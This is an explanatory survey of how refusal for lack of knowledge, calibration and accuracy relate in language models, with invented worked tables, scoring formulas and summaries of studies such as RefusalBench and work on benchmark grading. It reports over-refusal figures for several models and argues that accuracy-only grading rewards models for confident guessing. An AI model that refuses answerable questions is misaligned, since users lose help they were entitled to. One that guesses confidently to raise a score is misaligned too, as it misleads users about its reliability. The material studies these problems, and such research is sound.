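# How refusal rates, calibration and accuracy are related in language models

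## What do refusal, calibration and accuracy each measure?

When asked a factual question, a language model can give a correct answer, give a wrong answer or say that it does not know. Accuracy measures how often its answers are right. Refusal concerns which questions it declines to answer. Calibration measures whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. Developers want all three because users usually cannot tell a confident wrong answer from a right one. Researchers define each term in more than one way, and whether the three improve together depends partly on the definitions.

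Models also refuse for safety reasons, such as when a user asks how to build a weapon. In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) treat this as a separate problem from missing knowledge. From here on, "refusal" means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence, which many papers call abstention.

### Six possible outcomes

Counts of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals don't show whether the model was right to refuse. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore also classifies each question by whether the model should answer or refuse, given what it can answer without help. Combining these two classes with the three responses gives a table of six cells. The counts below are invented, for a model asked 100 questions.

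| | Correct answer | Refusal | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should answer (50) | A = 36 | B = 10 | C = 4 |
| Should refuse (50) | D = 6 | E = 30 | F = 14 |

Cell B holds the over-refusals and cell E the proper refusals. The basic measures follow by adding and dividing.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | (B + E) / all = 40/100 | 40% |
| Over-refusal rate | B / (A + B + C) = 10/50 | 20% |
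| Proper refusal rate | E / (D + E + F) = 30/50 | 60% |
| Answer precision | (A + D) / (A + C + D + F) = 42/60 | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | (A + D + E) / all = 72/100 | 72% |

Zhou and colleagues define overall accuracy only in words, as the combined share of correct answers and proper refusals, but their published figures fit the formula given here. A simpler measure divides correct answers by all questions and gives 42%. "Accuracy" could therefore mean 42%, 70% or 72% for the same hundred responses.

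Papers also use different names for the same measure. Feng and colleagues call answer precision "reliable accuracy", while *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls it "correct given attempted". Feng and colleagues also use effective reliability, which subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of correct ones and divides by the total number of questions, here giving (42 − 18)/100, or 0.24. Refusals count as zero, so a model's score rises when it refuses a question it would have got wrong and falls when it refuses one it would have got right.

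### Which questions should a model answer?

The rows of the table depend on a rule for when a model should refuse, and Feng and colleagues list three possible rules. Under the first, a model should refuse when the relevant knowledge was missing from its training data or came from unreliable sources. Under the second, it should refuse when its parameters do not encode the knowledge and it cannot infer the answer. Under the third, it should refuse when the answer it would give is wrong. They choose the third because users deal only with a model's text, not with its parameters or training data. They have the model answer every question once, always taking the most probable next token, and check the result. If that single answer is right, they count the question as one the model should answer.

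A single answer is a crude test because the same model can be right under one wording of the prompt and wrong under another. Zhou and colleagues instead use a classification based on repeated sampling, from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues write ten prompts, each starting with four randomly chosen example questions and their answers. For each prompt, they collect one greedy answer, in which the model always chooses the most probable token, and 16 sampled answers, in which a setting called temperature lets the model randomly choose less probable tokens. This gives 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question, which they sort as follows.

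| Category | Rule | Example, with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All greedy answers correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers correct, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | No greedy answer correct, at least one sampled answer correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
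| Unknown | No answer correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

For Scott McGrew, the model's greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", while "journalist" appeared only among the sampled answers. "Known" here refers only to a pattern in the model's outputs, not to anything inside the model.

Zhou and colleagues place highly known and maybe known questions in the "should answer" row and the other two categories in the "should refuse" row. With repeated sampling, the model can still get a maybe known question wrong when tested, which puts it in cell C, or a weakly known question right, which puts it in cell D. Both cells would be empty under the single-answer rule of Feng and colleagues, because a question counts as answerable exactly when the model's one answer to it is right.

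A question labeled "unknown" can still be counted in D. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 1% of samples. The chance that 160 independent samples all miss is 0.99 to the power of 160, or about 20%, so about one in five such questions would be labeled "unknown" although the model sometimes answers them correctly. Lucky guesses also put unknown questions in D, as do documents in the prompt that happen to point to the right answer.

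Researchers choose where to draw the line between the two rows. Gekhman and colleagues found that, for Google's PaLM 2-S model, 24% of facts in their data were highly known, 23% maybe known, 17% weakly known and 36% unknown. Under the rule of Zhou and colleagues, that model would answer 47% of the questions. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) keeps the four categories but uses 20 prompt variations, and its highly known and maybe known groups total 79%. The two figures come from different experiments, so we cannot attribute the gap to the number of prompts. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) drops the weakly known category and counts as maybe known any fact that the model gets right sometimes but not always. Readers therefore need to know how the researchers drew the line to interpret an over-refusal rate such as 20%.

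### Where a confidence figure comes from

Calibration needs a number for each answer, and the methods for getting one fall into three main families.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Feng and colleagues have the model answer, then prompt it for the probability that its answer is correct. This works with any model that can follow the instruction, but the stated probability is generated text and may not match how the model behaves. Pan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which stated confidence was systematically too high.

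Another method estimates confidence from the token probabilities that the model already computes. If an answer consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.72. This takes almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. It also measures confidence in a particular wording, so probability is split between "20 February" and "February 20" even though they are the same answer.

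The last family relies on agreement among repeated samples. Zhou and colleagues draw 16 responses to the same question, take the most frequent answer as the final one, and use the share of responses that match it as the confidence. If 12 of the 16 match, the confidence is 0.75. They also try a variant that subtracts the share of the second most frequent answer. If that answer appears three times, the confidence falls to 9/16, or about 0.56. Measuring agreement requires only the model's text, but the model has to generate 16 answers instead of one. The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, since 16 identical wrong answers yield a confidence of 1.

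These methods can give quite different results for the same model. Pan and colleagues compared three confidence estimators on Qwen3-32B and found that they disagreed. So any claim that a model is well calibrated depends on how its confidence was measured.

A system can also use confidence to decide when to refuse. Feng and colleagues discard any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold, which they choose on a separate set of questions to minimise the number of correct answers discarded plus the number of wrong answers let through. These refusals come from a rule outside the model and depend on confidence by design, whereas a model that writes "I don't know" itself does not necessarily do so when its confidence is low.

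### Three scores for confidence

The invented model attempted 60 questions and answered 42 correctly. It gave 40 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 34 were correct, and 20 with confidence 0.6, of which 8 were correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

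ECE = Σ (group size / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

In the first group, accuracy is 34/40 = 0.85, a gap of 0.05 from the average confidence. In the second, accuracy is 8/20 = 0.40, a gap of 0.20. The ECE is (40/60) × 0.05 + (20/60) × 0.20 = 0.10, where 0 would be perfect calibration.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), and it can be calculated without grouping answers. A correct answer at 0.9 contributes 0.01, a wrong one at 0.9 contributes 0.81, a correct one at 0.6 contributes 0.16, and a wrong one at 0.6 contributes 0.36. The score is (34 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 8 × 0.16 + 12 × 0.36)/60 = 10.8/60 = 0.18. Lower scores are better. Confident mistakes add the most, and here the six wrong answers at 0.9 account for almost half of the total.

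AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example contains 42 × 18 = 756 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 34 × 12 = 408 pairs, and 34 × 6 + 8 × 12 = 300 pairs are ties, which count as 150. AUROC is therefore (408 + 150)/756, or about 0.74.

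Pan and colleagues stress that ECE depends on the size of the confidence scores, while AUROC depends only on their order. If the model in the example had given 0.85 instead of 0.9 and 0.4 instead of 0.6, its ECE would drop from 0.10 to zero, but its AUROC would stay at 0.74. The Brier score depends on both size and order, and it would improve only from 0.18 to 0.165 because the ranking would not have improved.

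All three scores here cover only attempted answers. Zhou and colleagues also exclude refusals when they compute the Brier score, so a model's calibration result can change just because the model attempts different questions.

### Models that receive documents

A retrieval-augmented model combines a language model with a search system. The search system looks through a collection, such as Wikipedia or a company's files, for the documents that seem most relevant to a question and places them in the prompt with it. The language model then writes its answer based on both. Its parameters don't change, so the information in the documents is available only for that prompt.

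How much retrieval helps depends on the documents. If the question is when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended, a supporting document gives the date, 20 February 2022. An irrelevant document might describe the construction of the ski jump without mentioning a closing date, and a misleading one gives a wrong date. Search systems return all three kinds because a text can share a question's words without containing the answer. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* that retrieval generally improves performance on knowledge questions, but can lower it when the search is imperfect or the model uses the results poorly. Zhou and colleagues sort documents only into positive and negative, and a prompt in their experiments may contain, for example, one positive document and nine negative ones.

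Documents in the prompt also complicate the table of outcomes, because its rows are based on internal knowledge, meaning what the model can answer without a document. If a supporting document lets the model correctly answer a question in the "should refuse" row, it was right to answer, but the proper refusal rate counts this as a missed refusal. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their refusal measures do not suit this case. The measures remain informative when every document in the prompt is unhelpful.

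### What "better refusal" can mean

Besides the rates in the table, researchers report a refusal F1 score, which combines refusal precision and refusal recall. Refusal precision is the share of refusals that were proper, E/(B + E), which is 30/40 = 75% for the invented model. Refusal recall is the number of proper refusals divided by the number of cases in which the model either refused properly or gave a wrong answer. Feng and colleagues define it this way, and the published figures of Zhou and colleagues fit the formula E/(C + E + F), which gives 30/48 = 62.5% here. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower value, and is 0.68 for the invented model.

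Now suppose the developer tries two other system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question) on the same 100 questions. One instructs the model to be cautious, and the other instructs it to answer whenever it can. The counts are again invented.

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E | F | Refusal rate | Over-refusal rate | Refusal F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 14 | 40% | 20% | 0.68 |
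| Cautious | 16 | 33 | 1 | 4 | 40 | 6 | 73% | 66% | 0.67 |
| Bold | 43 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 26 | 18% | 4% | 0.49 |

Each prompt is the best of the three by one measure. With the cautious prompt, the model has the highest refusal rate and refuses ten more of the questions it should refuse, but it also loses 20 correct answers from the "should answer" row. With the bold prompt, the model almost never over-refuses, but it gives many more wrong answers. The original prompt has the highest F1 by a very small margin.

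Of these measures, the refusal rate is the weakest evidence of skill. Pan and colleagues observe that a developer can raise it by prompting for more caution, without making the model any better at telling the questions it can answer from those it cannot. A low over-refusal rate is also a poor target on its own, because a model that never refuses has a rate of zero. F1 penalizes both extremes, but the label is ambiguous. SimpleQA, a widely used test of short factual questions, has its own F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with answer precision. This score, 0.525 for the original prompt, measures the quality of the answers rather than the refusals.

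## Must an improvement in one bring an improvement in the others?

A cautious prompt makes a model refuse more often, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model's answer to a question has probability q of being right, answering earns on average

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

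points. Refusing always earns 0, so answering pays only when

q > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With λ = 3, its probability of being right must exceed 0.75, and with λ = 9, it must exceed 0.9.

A model whose confidence equaled q for every question would be perfectly calibrated and could apply the rule without mistakes. It would then answer only questions with q above the threshold, so its answer precision would be at least as high as the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026) derive this precision result in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They add that it describes ideal behavior, since a real model's confidence may differ from q and the model may not follow the rule.

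The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived an optimal rejection rule for pattern recognition systems, which assign each input to a class. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Chow's model sets separate penalties for misclassification and rejection, and the best classifier rejects an input when the expected penalty for classifying it exceeds the penalty for rejecting it. The same rule gives the threshold above if the penalties are the points lost compared with a correct answer, which are 1 for a refusal and 1 + λ for a wrong answer. The model should then refuse when (1 − q)(1 + λ) > 1, which is the same as q < λ/(1 + λ).

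### Why the usual grading makes guessing optimal

Most language model benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so λ = 0 and the threshold is zero. A model therefore raises its expected score by answering any question it has a chance of getting right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that grading that gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal helps to explain why models still produce plausible falsehoods after being trained not to. They compare a model that always admits when it is unsure with a copy that guesses instead. The copy scores higher because it gets some guesses right and loses nothing on the others. They also prove that refusing is never the best way to score, even when the model is unsure which answer the grader will accept. Any such grader gives 0 to every refusal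 and 1 to at least one other response, so whatever the model believes, some response has a positive chance of earning the point.

The same authors checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an admission of ignorance could score lower than a passable answer with factual errors.

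*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is the better model by share of correct answers, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses λ points, the scores per 100 questions are 20.6 − 76.8λ for o4-mini and 16.0 − 20.8λ for GPT-5-mini, so GPT-5-mini scores higher when λ is above about 0.08. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini refused only 1.5% of the questions and answered 21.8% correctly, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the table therefore came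 from refusing rather than from knowing less.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the scoring rule in the prompt. For a threshold t, the matching penalty is t/(1 − t), which is the first formula solved for λ. (For t = 0.75 this gives 3. The 2025 version lists 2, a slip that does not recur in the *Nature* version.)

Kalai and colleagues tested how a safeguard would affect developers' incentives, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system refused if they did not. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject it. GPT-5's correct answers fell from 49% to 42%, while the published scores imply that its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised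 all four models' scores at every penalty for wrong answers tested. At zero penalty, where refusing has no benefit, the second step picked the better of the two answers.

Stating the rule did not make the models follow it well. At both λ = 3 and λ = 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

The proof shows what a model would do if it maximized its test score, but not that grading causes the hallucinations users see. To make that causal link, Kalai and colleagues rely on the claim that developers choose data, architectures and training methods by benchmark scores. They did not test the link by changing the grading during development. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about grading but lists further causes of overconfidence, such as human raters who prefer confident, fluent answers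 and fine-tuning that sharpens a model's probabilities. Changing how benchmarks treat refusals would not remove those causes.

There are also practical objections to stated penalties. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely give a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. They also acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, wrong and refused ignores hedged answers and treats trivial and dangerous errors alike. They cite an earlier attempt to train a model on many thresholds, in which its hallucination rate barely changed with the threshold. They also cite another group's argument that a single model lacks the capacity to perform well at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues attribute the earlier attempt's failure to the training method and report a model whose refusals do follow the stated threshold.

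### Two models with the same knowledge

With λ = 0, a model's confidence has no effect on its score. Two hypothetical models, A and B, illustrate how confidence affects the score under other penalties. They differ only in the confidence they state. Both have a 0.9 chance of being right on each of 50 easy questions and a 0.3 chance on each of 50 hard ones. If they answer every question, each will average 45 + 15 = 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones.

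| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on easy questions | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Confidence on hard questions | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.245 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.234 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence and its accuracy are both 60%. Model B is overconfident by 0.09 on the easy questions and 0.40 on the hard ones, an average of 0.245.

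If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the threshold is 0.75, so B answers the easy questions and refuses the hard ones. Its expected correct answers fall from 60 to 45 and its wrong ones from 40 to 5, so its answer precision rises from 0.60 to 0.90. Its score rises from 60 − 3 × 40 = −60 to 45 − 3 × 5 = 30. Counting its 35 proper refusals, its overall accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

A's confidence is below the threshold on every question, so A refuses all 100 and scores 0. With a lower threshold, such as 0.5, it would answer all 100. To make A refuse exactly half, its developer would have to pick the questions at random. A would then give 30 correct answers and 20 wrong ones on average, and its precision would still be 0.60. Random refusal loses 30 correct answers to avoid 20 wrong ones, whereas B loses 15 to avoid 35. B is therefore better at refusing than A, even though it is worse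 calibrated.

### What rescaling confidence can repair

Despite this difference, the two Brier scores are almost equal, because B's better discrimination offsets its worse calibration. If we group answers by stated confidence, a standard identity separates the two parts:

Brier score = p(1 − p) + Σ w(c − a)² − Σ w(a − p)²

Here p is the accuracy over all answers. For each group, w is its share of the answers, c is its confidence and a is its accuracy. The (c − a)² term penalizes miscalibration, and the (a − p)² term rewards separating questions the model does well on from those it does badly on.

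| | Model A | Model B | Model B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Calibration penalty | 0 | 0.084 | 0 |
| Discrimination credit | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.234 | 0.15 |

The last column shows a repair that a developer can make without retraining the model. After checking B on questions with known answers, the developer replaces every 0.99 with 0.90 and every 0.70 with 0.30. ECE falls to zero, while AUROC stays at 0.81 because the order has not changed. No such repair exists for A, because any formula applied to 0.6 gives the same number for all 100 questions. Repairing A would require new information about which questions are hard.

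The discrimination credit depends on how much the groups differ in accuracy, not on which group has the higher confidence. A model that stated 0.3 on the easy questions and 0.9 on the hard ones would get the same credit as B, but its AUROC would be 0.19.

Rescaling can improve refusal when the developer calculates the threshold from the penalty for an error. The next table gives the expected score of each model for four penalties.

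| λ | Threshold | Model A | Model B | Model B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0 | −50 | 0 |

At λ = 1, B's inflated 0.70 is above the threshold, so B answers the hard questions and loses the 20 points it would have gained by refusing them. At λ = 19, even the easy questions are too risky to answer. B answers them anyway, while A refuses everything and scores higher. A calibrated model that follows the rule never has a negative expected score, because answers above the threshold earn at least zero on average. How far above zero the score can rise depends on the model's discrimination and knowledge.

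A developer can also move the cutoff without changing the confidence values. At λ = 1, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 would give the original B the full 40 points. Badly calibrated confidence can therefore still lead to good refusals if the developer tunes the cutoff, as Feng and colleagues do.

Moving the cutoff changes how many questions a model refuses but not how it ranks them. Pan and colleagues observed something close to this when they gave five models four system prompts encouraging different amounts of caution. They measured ranking by the correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. Across the prompts, the standard deviation of the refusal rate averaged 39% of its mean, compared with 9% for the ranking measure. More cautious prompts raised answer precision, as a higher cutoff would.

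A single rescaling or cutoff is not enough when the same confidence corresponds to different accuracy in different subjects. Suppose a model states 0.8 confidence on both capital cities and birthdays, but is right 90% of the time on capitals and 30% of the time on birthdays. With any shared cutoff, it would answer both kinds of question or refuse both. With a cutoff of 0.75 for capitals and 0.85 for birthdays, it would answer the first and refuse the second. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* makes this argument for image classifiers. It shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and it proposes a separate threshold for each class.

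### Leaving out the refused questions

With a cutoff of 0.75, B attempts only the 50 easy questions, on which its confidence is 0.99 and its accuracy is 90%. If researchers score only those answers, ECE is 0.09 instead of 0.245 and the Brier score is 0.098 instead of 0.234, although B's confidence values have not changed. AUROC worsens from 0.81 to 0.50 because all the remaining answers have the same confidence. Researchers could therefore use the same responses to report either that refusing improved B's calibration or that it eliminated B's discrimination.

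If B refused 50 questions at random, ECE would stay near 0.245 and AUROC near 0.81, because both groups would shrink by about the same proportion. The change comes from B refusing the questions on which it is most overconfident. Selective refusal can also make calibration look worse. A model that stated 0.99 on the easy questions and an accurate 0.30 on the hard ones would have an ECE of 0.045 over all 100 questions. If it refused the hard ones, its ECE would double to 0.09.

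Researchers can avoid this effect by collecting an answer and a confidence value for every question before they allow any refusals. Pan and colleagues use a related procedure to judge refusals. They run the model once with refusal allowed, then ask the refused questions again with a prompt that requires an answer, to see whether the model would have been right.

### Must a calibrated model make errors?

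Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions, so calibration and accuracy seem to be in direct conflict. Kalai and colleagues extend this theoretical result to models that are asked questions and can refuse to answer.

Both papers concern pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and "calibration" has a different meaning there. A model is calibrated if the responses to which it assigns more than a certain small probability make up the same share of its output as they do of the source of its training text. The difference between the two shares is δ. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because when the shares differ, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

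For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question. The share s matters because it estimates how often the model will face facts that it never saw, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. For birthdays m is 364. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the two correction terms take away about 0.02, and the error rate is at least 0.18 − δ.

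A model that made no errors on these questions would therefore need a δ of at least 0.18. δ concerns how often the model produces certain texts, whereas ECE concerns the confidence attached to an answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system makes no errors and has a large δ. If it stated 100% confidence in each answer, its ECE would be zero. The theorem limits how closely an error-free model can imitate its training text, but it does not prevent one system from having accurate answers, good refusals and calibrated confidence.

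### Which improvements force others

Perfect calibration guarantees a minimum answer precision if the model refuses whenever its confidence is below the threshold. However, a perfectly calibrated model may refuse every question, as A does at λ = 3. If a developer corrects each confidence value to the true accuracy of its group without merging groups, the Brier score falls by the whole calibration penalty. The expected score under the threshold rule also stays the same or rises, for any value of λ.

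However many questions a model must refuse, it preserves the most correct answers its knowledge allows by refusing those with the lowest true chance of success, q. A higher AUROC does not guarantee better refusals, because AUROC summarizes how well the model ranks questions over all cutoffs, and that ranking can improve overall while getting worse near the cutoff in use.

A refusal never adds a correct answer, so if a model refuses more questions and its other answers don't change, the share of all questions it answers correctly will either fall or stay the same. Precision may rise, as it does for B, or remain unchanged, as it does when A refuses at random.

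Better accuracy need not bring better calibration, or vice versa. Kalai and colleagues give two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, while a model that is always right and always states 0% confidence has an ECE of 1, the worst possible.

Learning more can make refusals worse. Suppose B learns the material behind the hard questions, so that its chance of answering them correctly rises from 0.3 to 0.9, but it still states 0.70 confidence on them. It could now answer 90 of the 100 questions correctly. With the cutoff at 0.75, it still refuses the same 50 and gives only 45 correct answers, and its over-refusals rise from 15 to 45. Yet its ECE over all 100 questions improves from 0.245 to 0.145, because 0.70 is closer to 0.9 than to 0.3. The same learning would raise A's ECE from 0 to 0.30, since A would still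 state 0.6 but be right 90% of the time.

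## Do more accurate models know better when to refuse?

In theory, a model can learn more without getting better at refusing, as model B did when it learned the hard material but kept its old confidence. Real models might still improve at both if the training that teaches them facts also teaches them which facts they lack. Researchers study this by giving many models the same questions and comparing how well they refuse. The comparison needs a measure that does not rise just because a model has learned more or refuses more often.

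### The Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues designed the Refusal Index, the ranking measure from their test of cautious prompts, for this purpose. It is Spearman's rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. The calculation ranks the questions by each probability and measures how well the two orders agree. A value of 1 means the more likely the model is to get a question wrong, the more likely it is to refuse it. A value of 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and a negative value means the model tends to refuse questions it is more likely to get right.

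Measuring the probabilities directly would take many samples per question, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two passes. In the first, the model is allowed to refuse. In the second, it must answer the questions it refused. Suppose the hypothetical model from earlier, which refused 40 of 100 questions and got 18 of the other 60 wrong, gets 10 of the 40 refused questions right in the second pass.

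| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in the first pass | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Answered in the first pass | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

If refusals were unrelated to errors, the model would have answered about 48% of the 40 refused questions, or 19, incorrectly. The actual number is 30, so the model is more likely to refuse questions it would get wrong.

To turn the table into a correlation, Pan and colleagues assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to refuse it and one for its difficulty. Across questions, both scores follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation ρ between them. The model refuses when the first score is above one cutoff, and its answer is wrong when the second score is above another. The totals determine the cutoffs: 40% of a standard normal distribution lies above 0.25, and 48% lies above 0.05.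 That leaves only ρ, and Pan and colleagues choose the value that makes the four counts most probable. Here it is about 0.65, because both scores then exceed their cutoffs for 30% of questions. The last step converts ρ to a rank correlation:

Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2) ≈ 0.63

Under this model, if two language models refuse the same share of questions and would answer the same number correctly without refusing, the one with the higher index refuses fewer of the questions it would have answered correctly.

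Pan and colleagues compared the index with a slower method, in which they sampled 100 responses to each question and used the share of non-refusals as the confidence. The index's correlation with the AUROC of that confidence was 0.85, the highest of any measure they tried.

### Results for 16 models

On SimpleQA, the index ranged from 0.12 to 0.52. The table shows six of the 16 models, with the share of wrong answers calculated by subtraction.

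| Model | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Answer precision | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 6% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5% | 74% | 21% | 20% | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3% | 68% | 29% | 12% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 36% | 26% | 59% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 60% | 36% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 41% | 51% | 14% | 0.12 |

Pan and colleagues report an R² of 0.235 between accuracy and the index, or 0.242 in the figure caption. This means a straight-line relationship with accuracy would account for less than a quarter of the differences in refusal.

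The accuracy measure complicates this result. Pan and colleagues describe it as the share of all questions answered correctly, so it falls whenever a model refuses a question it could have answered. Claude Sonnet 4 scores only 9% partly because it attempted so few questions. Recalculating R² from the published results for all 16 models gives about 0.01 with this measure and 0.23 with answer precision. The second value is close to the published ones, but selective refusal raises precision without any gain in knowledge. A fairer comparison would use each model's accuracy when it answers every question. The second pass supplies the answers the models refused to give at first, but the published results table omits this accuracy figure.

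Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the other differences between them, and in these comparisons higher accuracy came with better refusals in some families but not in others. Qwen3-235B answered 38% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B only 3%, yet their indices were almost equal. GPT-4.1 answered 34% correctly and GPT-4.1 mini 13%, with indices of 0.28 and 0.27. In two other families, the larger model refused better. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an index of 0.30 and Flash-Lite 0.12, while GLM-4.5 had 0.30 and GLM-4.5-Air 0.15.

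Pan and colleagues conclude that a model's family predicts its index better than its size or accuracy does. Both Claude models scored 0.52, the highest value. Most Qwen models were above the regression line, while all the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models were below it. Pan and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in training data and methods. That explanation is plausible, but they did not vary the training of any model, and several families have only one member in the sample.

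### How reliable is the index?

In the earlier comparison of system prompts, the index changed little when a model refused more or less often, except for Gemma-3-12B. The standard deviation of Gemma's index was 23% of its mean, compared with at most 9% for the other four models. The paper also gives Gemma an index of 0.25 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.19. The estimate lies outside the interval, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

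The normal distribution of the hidden scores is an assumption. Pan and colleagues tested it against three other forms of dependence and found that it had the best average fit. This is weak support, because a two-by-two table has only one free number once the refusal and error rates are fixed. Each of the four forms has at least one adjustable parameter, so it is hard to distinguish them from a single table. The stability across prompts is better evidence, since roughly the same ρ describes a model at several refusal rates. The assumption matters most when comparing models with very different refusal rates, such as GPT-4.1, which refused 6% of the questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused 93%.

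The method also assumes that a forced answer is the one the model would have given if it had not refused. Pan and colleagues cannot check this for refused questions, but when a model answered the same question under two different prompts, its answers were both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time. They also note that the method works only with models that follow instructions to refuse or to answer, and that it covers only refusals of factual questions for lack of knowledge. It also needs about 25% more questions than answer precision does to give an equally stable estimate, they report.

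Rankings of models by the index vary more than the index of a single model does. Across eight test settings, the agreement between rankings was 0.47, where 1 is complete agreement and random rankings score 0.25. In the settings that placed documents in the prompt, the index was lower when the documents did not contain the answer.

### Caution and skill in RefusalBench

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so whether a model should refuse depends on what it knows. Other tests use questions that nobody could answer from the information provided. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started with 100 questions, each paired with a Wikipedia passage, that all the leading models tested had answered correctly. It then used language models to alter the question or the passage according to one of 176 instructions. The altered passage might contain two contradictory revenue figures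 or omit the name that the question asks for, or the altered question might ask why a company's nonexistent Mars division failed.

Each instruction calls for a mild, moderate or severe alteration. Mild alterations leave the question answerable, but the model should refuse after moderate or severe ones. Four language models wrote the alterations, and an item entered the test only if all four approved it. A human expert accepted 93% of a sample of 180. The test has 1,600 items, and for each one a model must either answer from the passage or return a code that gives its reason for refusing.

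Among the leading models, those that refused fewer answerable questions tended to answer more unanswerable ones. The correlation between the two rates was −0.78. GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the answerable questions and answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable ones, while o4-mini refused 17.8% and answered 21.5%. We would expect this pattern if the models could identify unanswerable questions about equally well and differed mainly in caution.

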